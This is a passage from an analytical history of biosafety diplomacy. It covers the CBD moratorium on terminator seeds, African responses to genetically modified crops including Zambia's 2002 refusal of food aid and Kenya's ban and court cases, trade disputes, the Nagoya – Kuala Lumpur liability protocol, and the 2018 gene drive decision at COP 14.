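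The case-by-case wording came from a meeting on traditional knowledge in Granada in January 2006. Many developing countries wanted a lasting ban, while Australia and others wanted regulators to judge each new product separately. Brazil, which had helped delay the report in 2003, joined Argentina in proposing to reaffirm the 2000 decision. The compromise reaffirmed that decision but also invited research "on a case-by-case risk assessment basis", as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 January 2006* (2006) records.

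On its face, this phrase concerned research and did not authorise anyone to approve a crop. But a crop's risk assessment usually ends in a field trial, and opponents thought the phrase was meant to allow such trials. Sharratt says in *COP8 -Terminator Moratorium Upheld!* that a New Zealand government paper confirmed this. Sharratt worked for the campaign against the seeds, but Yarrow had also said publicly that there was no scientific reason for a ban before field trials.

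COP 8 opened in Curitiba, Brazil, on 20 March 2006, and farmers protested outside nearly every day. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 20–31 March 2006* (2006) names Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland as defenders of the new wording, while campaigners and news reports name Canada instead of Switzerland. Malaysia, speaking for the G-77 and China, called the wording "clearly unacceptable" because it could allow field tests, according to the Ban Terminator Campaign's *UN Upholds Moratorium on Terminator Seed Technology* (2006). The head of Uruguay's delegation told Osava that Latin American and Caribbean countries also agreed to keep the moratorium and reject case-by-case assessment.

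That regional agreement included Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, which had all belonged to the Miami Group in the Protocol talks. They probably joined because their interests were different this time. Rules on grain shipments would have cost Argentine exporters money, while sterile soybeans would have cost Argentine farmers money and mainly benefited foreign seed companies. Few developing countries expected to sell the technology or to need it, so they gave up little by opposing it everywhere.

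When neither side would move, the chair of the working group asked the governments that wanted case-by-case assessment to drop it or find wording that everyone could accept. On 24 March they offered to give up the whole Granada text. Malaysia then proposed adding that further research should stay within the mandate of the 2000 decision. The full meeting adopted both changes on 31 March in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *COP 8 Decision VIII/23*.

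Campaigners read the addition as a ban on field trials. This slightly overstates the text, because the 2000 decision permits trials once data can justify them. But the developing countries had kept the moratorium intact and removed the phrase most likely to weaken it.

### National laws and company pledges

Some governments had also passed their own laws, which are binding, unlike the COP's recommendation. Brazil's 2005 biosafety law prohibits the use, sale, registration, patenting and licensing of the technology. India's narrower 2001 plant variety law refuses registration to any variety that contains the technology, which denies the breeder exclusive rights over that variety. Both countries cited their laws in Granada, according to the Ban Terminator Campaign's *Granada's Grim Sowers Plow up Moratorium on Terminator* (2006).

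Brazil's position later came under domestic pressure. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Terminator seeds will not usher in an agricultural judgment day* (2013) describes a rule change Brazil was considering that year, which would have allowed work on sterile plants for making medicines but not on food crops.

Monsanto made the most important company pledge in 1999, before the COP acted. It promised not to introduce sterile seeds and repeated the promise several times, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *What's the controversy over 'terminator' seeds?*. Other companies later made similar pledges. A company can withdraw a pledge more easily than a legislature can repeal a law. Campaigners did not trust the pledges, particularly after Monsanto bought Delta & Pine Land.

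### Whether the moratorium worked

CBAN reports that nobody has field-tested or sold terminator seeds, so on paper the moratorium has been fully observed for a quarter of a century. The Convention's online record still marks paragraph 23 as active. The Genetic Literacy Project says the patents have expired. Campaigners, including CBAN, have since turned to gene drives, some of which would also use sterility, but to suppress wild pests.

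Much of that would probably have happened without the moratorium. In July 1999 a British minister told Parliament that nobody had put the technology into any crop (Hansard, 1999). By the time the COP acted, the leading company had promised not to sell it. The system needed several genes to work together reliably, and companies could instead protect their seeds with patents, contracts or hybrid varieties that farmers have little reason to replant.

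The United States offers a rough comparison because it never joined the Convention. It co-owned the main patent and its regulators were free to approve trials, yet the seeds did not reach American fields either. Something other than a duty under the Convention must have held companies back there. Public opposition is the most likely explanation, since Monsanto made its pledge during an international campaign. The moratorium may still have discouraged companies indirectly by making foreign markets look closed, but Monsanto made its pledge before the moratorium.

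Some governments' efforts to loosen the decision are the best evidence that it mattered. New Zealand probably would not have spent years on the wording if it had thought the text made no difference to field trials. A regulator's refusal of an application because of paragraph 23 would be stronger evidence, but no such refusal stands out in the record. The decision also gave campaigners a text to defend every two years and kept the issue in front of ministers. The moratorium seems to have reinforced existing restraint, and it may have mattered most around 2005 and 2006, when that restraint was under pressure.

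Two later decisions with the same legal form did not always stop those who wanted to go ahead. In 2008 COP 9 asked governments to prevent ocean fertilisation (adding iron or other nutrients to the sea so that plankton absorb carbon dioxide) until there was an adequate scientific basis and a global system of control, with an exception for small studies in coastal waters. In early 2009 German and Indian scientists fertilised a patch of the open Southern Ocean, with the German research ministry's permission and over the environment ministry's objections. India, which had called for a complete ban on terminator seeds, was a partner in that experiment. In 2010 COP 10 invited governments to apply a similar halt to any climate geoengineering that may affect biodiversity, again with an exception for small, controlled studies. In 2012 a private company put about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the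 Pacific off Canada, a party to the Convention, and the COP had no means of punishing anyone for it.

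## How countries used the Protocol after 2000, and the fight over liability

The Protocol lets a country refuse a modified organism, but each government decides how readily to use that right. African governments have used it in very different ways since 2000, and several have changed their minds.

### A model law stricter than the treaty

In 2001 the Organisation of African Unity, which became the African Union the next year, completed a model biosafety law for its members. The law restored much of what the African Group had lost or seen weakened in the Protocol. It requires written approval to import a modified organism, move it through the country, use it in a laboratory or sell a product made from it. Officials must weigh socio-economic effects. Importers are strictly liable, meaning they pay for any harm the organism causes even if they were not careless. In 2003 African Union ministers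 urged governments to base their own laws on the model.

Egziabher's own country, Ethiopia, passed a strict law in 2009. Its parliament loosened the law in 2015 to make research easier, and in 2018 the government approved modified cotton, which it wanted for the country's textile industry.

### Zambia's refusal of food aid

In 2002 drought and poor harvests left about 13 million people in southern Africa short of food, between 2 and 3 million of them in Zambia. The United States offered maize from its ordinary stocks, which contained both genetically modified and unmodified grain. President Levy Mwanawasa refused it in August and called it poison. The government then sent scientists to South Africa, Europe and the United States, and confirmed the refusal in October after they advised that there was too little evidence that the maize was safe for Zambians.

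The Protocol was not yet in force, so Zambia was not following its procedures, but officials reasoned much as Article 10.6 allows. They argued that the safety evidence came from countries where maize is a small part of the diet, while many Zambians eat it at nearly every meal. They also expected farmers to plant some of the grain, which would then cross with local varieties, and Zambia might then lose farm exports to Europe. The country had no biosafety law and little capacity to run its own tests.

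American officials blamed European governments and campaigners for frightening Zambians away from food that Americans ate every day. Critics of the United States asked why it had offered its own surplus grain instead of money to buy unmodified maize in the region.

The choices of neighbouring countries help in judging these accounts. Lesotho, Mozambique and Zimbabwe accepted modified maize if it was milled first, because milled grain can't be planted. Milling would have dealt with Zambia's worry about seed and most of its worry about exports. Zambia refused milled maize too, so fear for health or distrust of the donor must have mattered a good deal.

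The harm is also in dispute. The refusal delayed food for people who needed it. The World Food Programme had to remove maize already in the country, and reporters described hungry villagers breaking into a store. But the agency found unmodified food elsewhere, the next harvest was good, and the mass starvation some had predicted did not happen. Claims that the refusal killed tens of thousands rest on forecasts made during the crisis.

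### Kenya's ban and the courts

Kenya had a biosafety law from 2009 and a regulator, the National Biosafety Authority, to judge applications one at a time. On 8 November 2012 the Cabinet bypassed both and told the health minister to ban open cultivation of modified crops and imports of modified food and feed until scientists had reviewed the effects on health. Weeks earlier a French team under Gilles-Éric Séralini had reported tumours in rats fed modified maize, in a paper that the journal retracted in 2013. A Kenyan task force finished its review in 2014, but the government never published it, according to the appeal ruling in Kenya Law's *Kenya Peasants League v Attorney General & 19 others* (2025). The ban stayed in place for another eight years.

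In October 2022, during a drought, President William Ruto's Cabinet lifted Kenya's ban on genetically modified crops and cited the Protocol in support. At least four petitions challenged the decision. That December the High Court invoked the precautionary principle and suspended the decision until it could hear expert witnesses.

The High Court never heard the case on its merits. The Law Society of Kenya had brought a separate case in the Environment and Land Court, which dismissed it in October 2023 for lack of scientific evidence, as Down To Earth's *Kenya's high court dismisses anti-GMO cases* reports. In November 2024 the High Court struck out the remaining petitions because it considered the question already decided.

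The Kenya Peasants League, a farmers' organisation, appealed. On 7 March 2025 the Court of Appeal ordered the government to take no further step towards allowing imports while the appeal was pending. The judges reasoned that modified crops reproduce and cross with other varieties, and noted that the government's side had not disputed how hard this would be to reverse. They thought this made a delay of "a couple of months" well worthwhile, though they did not find that modified food was dangerous.

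It took much longer. Kenya News Agency's *KPL champions indigenous seeds, opposes GMOs ahead of key court ruling* gave 24 April 2026 as the date for the judgment. In September 2026, *Drought-hit Kenya should lift ban on GMO maize imports* (Sihlobo, 2026) still treated the ban as an obstacle to trade.

By then drought had ruined much of the maize crop, and Kenya needed to import about 2 million of the 4 million tonnes it uses in a year. Kenyans eat white maize, which few countries grow in quantity. Sihlobo points to South Africa, which had harvested a record 17.4 million tonnes and consumes 12 million, but most South African maize is genetically modified. As South Africa's presidential envoy on agriculture, Sihlobo has an interest in the sale, although the figures for Kenya's shortage come from the US Department of Agriculture. Zambia also grows white maize, without using modified varieties,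 so the cost of the ban depends partly on how much Zambia can spare and at what price.

Meanwhile Kenya has moved closer to growing modified maize itself. In 2025 the National Biosafety Authority approved Bt maize, which carries a bacterial gene that protects it from insects. Milling MEA's *Kenyan scientists defend voluntary adoption of Bt maize* reports that a public research organisation and an African foundation had jointly applied for the approval. Opponents challenged the approval in the High Court in Kisumu, which heard final arguments in June 2026, according to Eastleigh Voice's *Court hears final arguments in GMO maize case*.

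In July 2026 the Authority told border officials to release modified plants, animals, microorganisms and veterinary vaccines only with its clearance, as allAfrica's *NBA Tightens GMO Import Rules, Requires Mandatory Clearance* (2026) reports. This is close to the case-by-case screening that the Protocol's drafters intended. Since 2022 Kenya's government has wanted to admit modified crops under such a system, while farmers' groups have gone to court to keep them out, and a Kenyan delegate at a treaty meeting can present only one of those positions.

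### Where African farmers grow modified crops

South Africa has grown modified crops since the late 1990s, and modified varieties now make up more than four-fifths of its maize. Nigeria approved insect-resistant cotton in 2018, cowpea in 2019 and maize in 2024. In the mid-2020s farmers in seven African countries were growing modified crops commercially: Eswatini, Ethiopia, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Sudan. Ghana had also approved a modified cowpea. Kenya grew cotton, which its Cabinet had allowed in 2019 while the country's general ban was still in place.

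At the other extreme, Leny (2026), in *Maize tangled in policy debates on price, GMOs*, lists Algeria, Madagascar and Zimbabwe as banning both imports and cultivation, though Zimbabwe has let in modified maize for milling during droughts. Most of Africa's 54 states are on neither list. Many have never approved a modified crop, and because silence does not count as consent under the Protocol, a country can keep modified seed out without announcing a ban.

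Courts and markets have both undone approvals. In October 2024 South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal set aside the approval of a drought-tolerant Monsanto maize because officials had not properly considered evidence of possible harm. The court relied partly on the precautionary principle. South Africa is by far Africa's largest grower of genetically modified crops, so a country can apply precaution to one crop while planting others on a large scale.

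Burkina Faso gave up a modified crop for commercial reasons. Its farmers began planting insect-resistant cotton in 2008, and within six years the crop covered most of the country's cotton land. Yields rose, but the fibres were shorter than those of the older varieties, which had earned a premium on the world market. The cotton companies phased the crop out by 2016 and sought compensation from Monsanto. The government did not turn against biotechnology in general, and the country later hosted a research project on gene drives.

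### Whether African precaution came from Europe

The American political scientist Robert Paarlberg gave the best-known explanation for the slow spread of genetically modified crops in Africa in *Starved for Science* (2008). At the time, South Africa was the only African country where farmers had long grown them commercially. Paarlberg argued that African governments had taken their caution from Europe, and that their farmers were too poor to go without the technology. Europe lost little by refusing it, because its farmers already had high yields and its consumers had plenty of food.

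Paarlberg traced this influence partly to trade. African countries sell far more farm produce to Europe than to the United States, and exporters feared losing buyers. Namibia, for example, stopped feeding modified South African maize to its cattle to protect beef sales to Europe. Donors also paid for programmes that helped governments write biosafety laws, often modelled on European ones, and European campaign groups supported African groups.

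The crops that governments approved first fit the trade explanation fairly well. Cotton is mainly a fibre, and West Africans eat most of the cowpeas they grow, so approving them put few food exports to Europe at risk. Maize, the staple in much of eastern and southern Africa, came later and met more resistance.

But the treaty talks do not fit the idea that Africans were following Europe. The African Group asked for stricter rules than the EU wanted, and the EU helped to defeat several of them. The African model law also went further than the Protocol, which had satisfied the EU. European markets and money probably gave African governments more reason to be cautious, but many of their officials had reasons of their own.

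Paarlberg has good evidence on yields. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies and found that modified crops raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68% on average, with larger gains in developing countries. Most of the gain came from insect-resistant crops. Much of the evidence from developing countries came from Asia, but Kenya has insect pests too. In the Kisumu case, the seed breeder Stephen Mugo argued for Bt maize as protection against them. Milling MEA reported an estimate in court submissions that Kenya loses more than 400,000 tonnes of maize a year to stem borers.

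Wesseler and colleagues (2017), in *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa*, estimated that adopting modified maize in 2006 could have saved between 440 and 4,000 lives in Kenya over the following decade. The range is wide because the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about who would have planted the seed and who would have eaten the extra grain.

Kenyan critics reply that pests are not the main reason for poor harvests. Leny reports that yields stay low even though good hybrid seed is available, because many farmers use little fertiliser and work degraded soil. South Africa's Makhathini Flats give this view some support. Smallholders there took up insect-resistant cotton quickly and did well at first. But they could not pay for a crop without credit, and most stopped growing cotton when the local company that had lent them money for seed could no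 longer recover its loans, even though the gene still worked against the insects.

Burkina Faso fits less easily into either side's argument. Its farmers harvested more cotton, as Paarlberg would predict, but its cotton companies earned less per kilogram, as critics of imported technology might have feared. Dowd-Uribe and Schnurr (2016), in *Burkina Faso's reversal on genetically modified cotton and the implications for Africa*, link the fibre problem to the way Monsanto bred its trait into local varieties, whose quality the country's own breeders had spent decades improving.

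The other main objection is about control of seed. Ann Maina of the Biodiversity and Biosafety Association of Kenya describes the struggle over seed as one against corporate control of livelihoods. Farmers fear dependence on seed companies, which also worried negotiators in the 1990s, and lawsuits if patented genes spread into their fields. Mugo told the court that more than five years of modified cotton in Kenya had led to no monopoly and no disputes over pollen. This evidence is useful but may not apply to maize, because many farmers save maize seed from their own harvest, whereas they grow cotton to sell.

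Keeping out modified crops does not restore farmers' control over seed, because the same companies already sell hybrids and farm chemicals in Kenya. The High Court in Machakos provided a more direct remedy in November 2025, when it struck down rules that restricted farmers from saving and sharing indigenous seed. If more courts and parliaments protect farmers this way, seed control will become a weaker reason for refusing modified crops.

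Some African farmers have probably lost income because of precaution, particularly where insects do a lot of damage and the local varieties would have suited the new trait. The losses are probably smaller than critics of regulation such as Paarlberg tend to suppose, because farmers without credit or fertiliser gain less from better seed.

### Precaution before trade panels

The Protocol's preamble had left open what would happen if a refusal came before a trade panel. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO about the EU, which had approved no new modified crops for several years. American officials said Europe's attitude was also keeping the crops out of Africa. In 2006 the panel found that the EU had unduly delayed approvals. It declined to take the Protocol into account because the three complainants had not joined it. A country could therefore use its right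 to refuse and still lose a trade case to an exporter outside the treaty.

Mexico tested this again with maize, which farmers first domesticated there and still grow in dozens of native varieties. A Mexican court had suspended permits for commercial planting of modified maize in 2013. In February 2023 President Andrés Manuel López Obrador went further with a decree that banned modified maize in dough and tortillas and told officials to phase it out of animal feed and other foods.

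Mexico buys more American maize than almost any other country, most of it genetically modified and most of it for feed. The United States challenged the decree under the USMCA, its trade agreement with Mexico and Canada. Mexico argued that Mexicans eat far more maize than Americans do, and in less processed forms, and that it had to protect native varieties from modified genes. American lawyers replied that Mexico had never properly assessed the risks.

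On 20 December 2024 the panel upheld all seven American claims. The agreement requires restrictions to be based on a suitable risk assessment and on scientific principles, and the panel found that Mexico's were based on neither. It took Mexico's concerns seriously but found that a general appeal to uncertainty was not enough. The Protocol also requires a risk assessment, and since Mexico had not done one to the panel's satisfaction, the case did not show how a precautionary refusal backed by an adequate assessment would fare.

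Mexico complied in February 2025 by declaring the disputed parts of the decree without effect. In March it amended its constitution to ban planting modified maize. The panel had not ruled on planting, because the United States had challenged only the limits on how Mexicans could use the grain. Mexico therefore lost its import control but kept a ban on growing the crop. Few African countries have faced such a case, perhaps because their markets are too small to be worth a lawsuit.

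### The demand for binding liability

In 2004 the parties took up the question of who pays when a modified organism does damage, which Article 27 had postponed. They set up a working group under Jimena Nieto of Colombia and René Lefeber of the Netherlands. By its fifth meeting, in Cartagena in March 2008, the group's draft was still 53 pages long.

The parties were choosing mainly between two approaches. Under civil liability, someone who suffers damage sues whoever caused it. Under the administrative approach, a public authority orders the operator (the person in control of the organism) to repair damage to nature, or repairs it and bills the operator. For example, pollen from imported maize might cross with a farmer's native variety and spoil the seed, so that the farmer loses a sale. The administrative approach might require the operator to restore the native variety, but the farmer would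 need civil liability to recover the lost income.

Importing countries wanted civil liability for this reason, and many had little experience of the administrative approach. They also wanted it to be strict, so that a farmer would have to show only that the organism caused the damage. Under fault-based liability, the farmer would also have to show that the operator was careless, which is difficult when the evidence is in a company's files.

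Nieto and Lefeber proposed a compromise in which only the administrative approach could be binding. Voluntary guidelines would cover civil liability, with fault as the default standard. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 12–19 March 2008* (2008) records that Zambia, speaking for the African Group, rejected the guidelines and called for a binding civil liability scheme alongside the administrative rules. Norway and many developing countries insisted on strict liability. Malaysia argued that the Protocol's precautionary approach already recognised that modified organisms carried inherent risk.

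New Zealand, Japan and the Philippines supported fault-based liability. The Philippines did not consider the organisms inherently dangerous and had been growing modified maize since 2003. Delegates also disagreed about who should have to prove what caused the damage. Ethiopia, Malaysia, Bangladesh, Cuba and Bolivia, among others, wanted the accused operator to prove it had not caused the damage, while Mexico and Argentina wanted to leave the burden of proof with the claimant. India and the European Community wanted to leave the matter to national law.

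Developing countries also disagreed about how to pay for damage. Many delegations opposed requiring importers to show that they could pay for it. Brazil, by then a large exporter of modified soybeans, warned that such a requirement could hinder trade among developing countries, and the African Group preferred to leave the matter to each government. The African Group, India, Cuba and Bangladesh wanted states to cover what an operator could not pay. China, Mexico, Japan and the European Community wanted to delete that proposal.

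Six large biotechnology companies offered an alternative. They were considering a contract among themselves to pay for proven damage to biodiversity. The companies would have written its terms, and it would not have covered a farmer's lost sales. Palau's delegate replied that if the companies were so confident in their products, they had no reason to fear strict liability.

### The Supplementary Protocol

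At their meeting in Bonn in May 2008, the parties missed Article 27's four-year deadline for agreeing on a liability regime. They did agree on its outline, which was a binding treaty based on the administrative approach, with one provision on civil liability, complemented by non-binding guidelines. This gave the African Group a treaty, but without the binding civil liability it had asked for. At the next round, in Mexico City, the African Group and Malaysia tried to have the definition of damage refer to human health, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 February 2009* (2009).

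According to Third World Resurgence, the last disputes were about processed products and whether governments could require operators to set money aside for damage. Delegates left processed products out of the treaty text and agreed on a clause that lets countries require such financial security under their own law, provided they respect their other international obligations. The parties adopted the *Nagoya – Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol on Liability and Redress* (2010) in Nagoya on 15 October 2010. Its preamble reaffirms the precautionary approach.

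It applies to damage from modified organisms if the damage began with a movement across a border. The damage must be a significant harm to biodiversity that can be measured or otherwise observed. Risks to human health also count, but only alongside harm to biodiversity. Pollen that spreads without any noticeable effect would not qualify.

When such damage occurs, the operator must tell the authorities, assess the damage and take reasonable steps to contain and repair it. The operator must also act beforehand if damage is sufficiently likely. GeneConvene's *The Nagoya – Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol* explains that an authority may do the work itself and recover the cost, and that "operator" covers anyone in direct or indirect control of the organism. Each country decides in its own law who counts as the operator, so it could be the developer, the importer or the farmer.

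For private claims, countries may apply their existing civil liability law, write new rules for modified organisms, or both. No country has to adopt strict liability. A farmer's chance of compensation therefore still depends on where the damage happens, which the African Group had hoped to change.

The treaty needed 40 ratifications and did not enter into force until 5 March 2018. According to the Biosafety Clearing-House's *The Nagoya – Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol*, it had 55 parties in September 2025, about a third as many as the Cartagena Protocol. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Parties to Nagoya – Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol* lists 30 European parties, including the EU, and only 12 African ones, among them Nigeria, Uganda and Burkina Faso.

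Ethiopia and Zambia, which had argued the African case, have not joined, and neither have Kenya and South Africa. Of the six African countries that negotiated in Mexico City, only Burkina Faso and Liberia are parties. Some governments may have seen little point in ratifying a text much weaker than they had demanded, since they could already impose strict liability under their own laws. Others may lack the staff to implement it.

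None of the six countries of the old Miami Group has joined either. An African authority can order an importer in its territory to repair the damage. But if the importer cannot pay and the seed company has no assets there, the treaty gives the authority no way to make the company's home government collect the money.

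## Gene drives: why the African Group opposed a moratorium

In November 2018 the Convention's parties met in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, for COP 14. One proposal would have asked governments not to release organisms with engineered gene drives. African governments had led the demand for precaution in the 1990s and had helped to defend the moratorium on terminator seeds, but this time the African Group opposed a moratorium. The usual explanation is malaria, which accounts for much of the change but not all of it.

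### How an engineered gene drive spreads

A mosquito carries its chromosomes in pairs, one from each parent, and passes on one of each pair at random. A gene on only one chromosome of a pair therefore reaches about half the mosquito's offspring.

An engineered gene drive changes these odds. Researchers insert it at a chosen spot on one chromosome, along with the genes for a cutting tool, usually the gene-editing system CRISPR. In the cells that will become eggs or sperm, the tool cuts the partner chromosome at the matching spot. The cell repairs the break using the intact chromosome as a template, which copies the drive across. Both chromosomes then carry the drive, so nearly every offspring inherits it.

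Suppose 1% of the males and 1% of the females in a large population carry a drive, the copying never fails, and carriers breed as well as other mosquitoes. A mosquito in the next generation will lack the drive only if neither parent had it. The chance of that is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, so about 2% of the new generation carry the drive. Repeating the calculation gives 4% in the second generation, then 8%, 15%, 28%, 47%, 72% and, in the eighth, 92%. An ordinary gene that started at the same level would stay at about 1%. A mosquito generation takes a few weeks, so the drive could spread through most of the population within a year.

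Real drives spread less smoothly because the cell sometimes joins the cut ends without copying the drive. This can alter the site so that the tool no longer recognises it, making the mosquito resistant. If the drive harms its carriers, resistant mosquitoes will leave more offspring. Saez (2018), in *Gene Editing*, quotes Eva Sirinathsinghji, a biosafety researcher and critic of the technology, on how quickly resistance developed in the first gene drive mosquitoes, which scientists described in 2015.

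Two months before COP 14, a team at Imperial College London reported a drive that largely avoided this problem. It targets DNA that female mosquitoes need to develop normally, so most mutations there are harmful. Females with one copy of the drive can still breed, but those with two can't bite or lay eggs. In laboratory cages, the drive spread and the populations died out within 7 to 11 generations. Wild populations are much larger and more varied, so resistance has more chances to arise in them.

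A drive of this kind needs only a few carriers to get started, so a release in one country can affect another if some carriers cross the border and breed. ETC Group's *United Nations Hits the Brakes on Gene Drives* (2018), a campaign press release, cites research suggesting that high winds routinely blow malaria mosquitoes long distances across Africa.

The Protocol's advance informed agreement procedure gives the neighbouring country no say in this, because nobody has exported anything. Under Article 17, a government has to notify its neighbours if a release may spread to them and is likely to do significant harm, but it doesn't need their consent. Scientists have designed drives that should fade out after some generations, but the malaria projects have mostly aimed for drives that persist, which would need fewer releases and less money.

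### Malaria in Africa

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, out of 282 million cases. WHO's *World malaria report 2025* (2025) attributes 95% of the deaths and 94% of the cases to its African Region, which covers most of the continent. Three-quarters of those who died there were children under five.

Progress against malaria has slowed. The region's death rate more than halved between 2000 and 2015 but fell by only 17% over the next nine years, and the rate of new cases barely changed. Fewer than half of the people at risk in sub-Saharan Africa slept under a treated net in 2024. Of the 53 countries that reported on resistance, 48 had mosquitoes resistant to the insecticide most often used on nets. The world spent $3.9 billion on malaria, against a target of $9.3 billion.

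A working gene drive would avoid some of these difficulties. It would not depend on families using a net every night or reaching a clinic in time. It would also cost little to maintain because it spreads by itself, which is also why it would be hard to recall.

### The campaign for a moratorium

At the Convention on Biological Diversity's COP 13 in Cancún, Mexico, in December 2016, more than 160 organisations asked governments to stop both the development and the release of gene drives. The parties discussed gene drives under the agenda item on synthetic biology, the design and redesign of living things. They did not adopt a moratorium. In their decision, *Synthetic biology*, they reaffirmed a precautionary approach and noted that earlier guidance, which called for risk assessments before field trials, could also apply to some organisms with gene drives.

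GMWatch's *Four steps forward, one leap back on global governance of synthetic biology* claims that Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Brazil opposed even mentioning gene drives in Cancún. GMWatch campaigns against genetic engineering, but its account is plausible because journalists found that Canada and New Zealand opposed a moratorium again two years later.

By COP 14 the disagreement was over a few words. The draft from the Convention's scientific advisers called on governments to apply a precautionary approach either "with regard to" or "and refrain from" the release of gene drive organisms, with both options in square brackets. The first would have asked governments to be careful, while the second would have been a moratorium. In *Synthetic Biology, Genome Editing and Gene Drives* (2018), a briefing for delegates, campaigners at ETC Group asked for rules that would prevent any release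 into the environment.

According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–28 November 2018* (2018), the EU suggested early on, as a compromise, that governments refrain from releases unless someone had assessed the risks and put safety measures in place. Norway and Indonesia also wanted governments to consider social, cultural and ethical effects. Imperial College London told delegates that a ban could seriously hamper research, and gene drive scientists made the same argument in an open letter. Much of the bargaining then moved to a smaller group, which spent a good part of its time on the separate question of whether to mention genome editing (precise changes to an organism's existing DNA).

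### Which governments wanted a moratorium

The official record does not show which countries supported a moratorium, because COP decisions don't list who argued for what. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin attributes the call for one only to an indigenous peoples' forum and to La Via Campesina, an international movement of small farmers, neither of which could vote. Unnamed sources told Saez, a journalist covering the talks, that Bolivia was actively supporting a moratorium and that Madagascar also supported it. ETC Group adds unnamed "Caribbean countries" to the supporters.

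The evidence of support for a moratorium is strongest for Bolivia, which took strict positions throughout the biotechnology talks. A reporter from the other side of the debate also described Bolivia as the country pressing for caution, but wrote that it asked for more risk assessment and said it was willing to compromise. Madagascar's support would be more interesting because the country belongs to the African Group, but the only evidence of it comes from Saez's sources.

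Concern about gene drive releases was widespread, but few governments can be shown to have asked for a moratorium by name. The EU and Switzerland, which had defended or tolerated stricter rules on modified crops, took what Saez's sources called moderate positions. Canada, Argentina and New Zealand opposed a moratorium, so consensus would have been unlikely even if the African Group had supported one. Even so, campaigners later described the African Group as at odds with the rest of the world. Mayet, Lim and Sirinathsinghji, three critics of gene drives, wrote that "the global community was acutely concerned" about releases.

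### What the African Group said

Nigeria and South Africa spoke for the African Group on this item. Rufus Ebegba, the head of Nigeria's biosafety agency, objected to the word "refrain", which he said meant "stopping the clock" on research. A spokesman for Malawi's natural resources ministry said a moratorium would hold back developing countries in farming, health and technology. Isaac (2018) interviewed both for *AU drums support for synthetic biology, gene drives*, an article from the Alliance for Science, which promotes biotechnology and has received money from the Gates Foundation. The article is still credible on this point because it quotes named officials, and Saez's sources and the officials' African critics describe the same position.

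Ebegba exaggerated the effect of the word. The bracketed text was about releases, so laboratory work could have continued. But field trials would have had to stop, and funders might not have kept paying to develop a drive that nobody could test outdoors.

The African Group still supported precaution. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, it favoured more guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives and wanted the Convention's expert group on synthetic biology to continue. Its position had changed most on genome editing, which it did not want the text to emphasise because the technique could help economic development. This put it on the same side as Argentina and Canada, two members of the former Miami Group.

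African states did not all agree. Egypt, the meeting's host, wanted the Convention to review genome editing, while the African Group wanted the reference to it deleted. Isaac's claim that all 54 countries of the African Union had taken a firm stand for gene drives is therefore too strong.

The African Union had nevertheless endorsed the research. In June 2018 its development agency published a report in which the Union's expert panel on emerging technologies called gene drives "realistic options for effective disease control". The panel expected development to take many years and recommended moving in steps from the laboratory to full release, with monitoring and a risk assessment along the way. A moratorium on all releases would have blocked the later steps. The African Centre for Biodiversity, a South African campaign group, replied that the technology was too new and unproven to justify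 the panel's optimism.

### What the parties agreed

COP 14 adopted decision 14/19 on 29 November 2018. Three paragraphs of the decision deal directly with the release of gene drives (full text in Convention on Biological Diversity, *Synthetic biology*).

In paragraph 9, the parties recognise that these organisms could do harm. They state that "research and analysis are needed" before anyone considers releasing them, and that specific guidance "may be useful" for assessing the risks case by case.

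The Convention's expert group had concluded that developers might need the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous peoples and local communities where a release could affect their knowledge, livelihoods or use of land and water. In paragraph 10, the parties only "note" this conclusion, which is the usual way to mention an idea without adopting it.

Paragraph 11 is the main one. It calls on all governments, including those outside the Convention, to apply a precautionary approach and to "only consider" introducing gene drive organisms into the environment under three conditions. These also apply to experimental releases:

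- Someone has carried out a scientifically sound risk assessment of the particular case.
- Measures are in place to avoid or minimise harm, "as appropriate".
- Where appropriate, someone has sought or obtained the consent, or the "approval and involvement", of indigenous peoples and local communities that the release might affect, in line with national circumstances and law.

This is close in substance to the EU's compromise, because asking governments to refrain from releases unless they have met certain conditions rules out the same releases as asking them to proceed only when they have met them. The African Group removed the word "refrain", which it disliked, but accepted most of the EU's conditions.

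The conditions are looser than they first appear. A government must assess the risks, but the paragraph sets no limit on how high they can be. The terminator decision of 2000 was stricter because it called for scientists to validate the conditions for safe and beneficial use before any sale. Under the consent clause, a government that "sought" consent and failed to get it could argue that it has complied. The clause also covers communities but not states, so a neighbouring government still has no right to refuse.

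### Why both sides claimed success

Campaigners did not get the moratorium, but they called the decision a landmark. Jim Thomas of ETC Group told Saez (2018, *UN Biodiversity Convention Agrees On Precautionary Approach To Synthetic Biology*) that the consent clause might be a very high barrier in practice. A drive could spread across much of Africa, so it might affect communities almost anywhere on the continent. La Via Campesina was less satisfied and said the UN should have agreed on a clear moratorium.

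Thomas's interpretation is possible, but his organisation presented it as settled. ETC Group wrote that governments "must seek the approval" of affected communities, but the text only calls on them to do so and qualifies the request twice. Mayet and colleagues considered the conditions as good as an explicit moratorium for African countries, because so few could carry out a proper assessment. They also quote Thomas as saying that nothing in the text mentions benefits, which is wrong. Paragraph 2 recognises the potential benefits of synthetic biology, and paragraph 13 contains a request for governments to share what they learn about benefits as well as harms, including those of particular gene drive applications.

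Supporters of the research read the decision the opposite way. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research (2024), an advocacy group for the field, calls it "cautious but supportive". The decision is cautious and leaves a way for projects to go ahead, but its three paragraphs on release do not encourage the development of gene drives. The disagreement suited both sides, because campaigners could demand that governments meet the conditions and researchers could tell funders that their work was still permitted.

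### Whether expected health benefits explain the change

Africans had more to gain from gene drives than from almost any earlier biotechnology. Unlike terminator seeds, which would mainly have benefited foreign companies, a successful gene drive would mainly benefit African children. Oumar Traoré, director of Burkina Faso's national biosafety laboratory, told Isaac that synthetic biology could give the continent a way to deal with malaria and other diseases.

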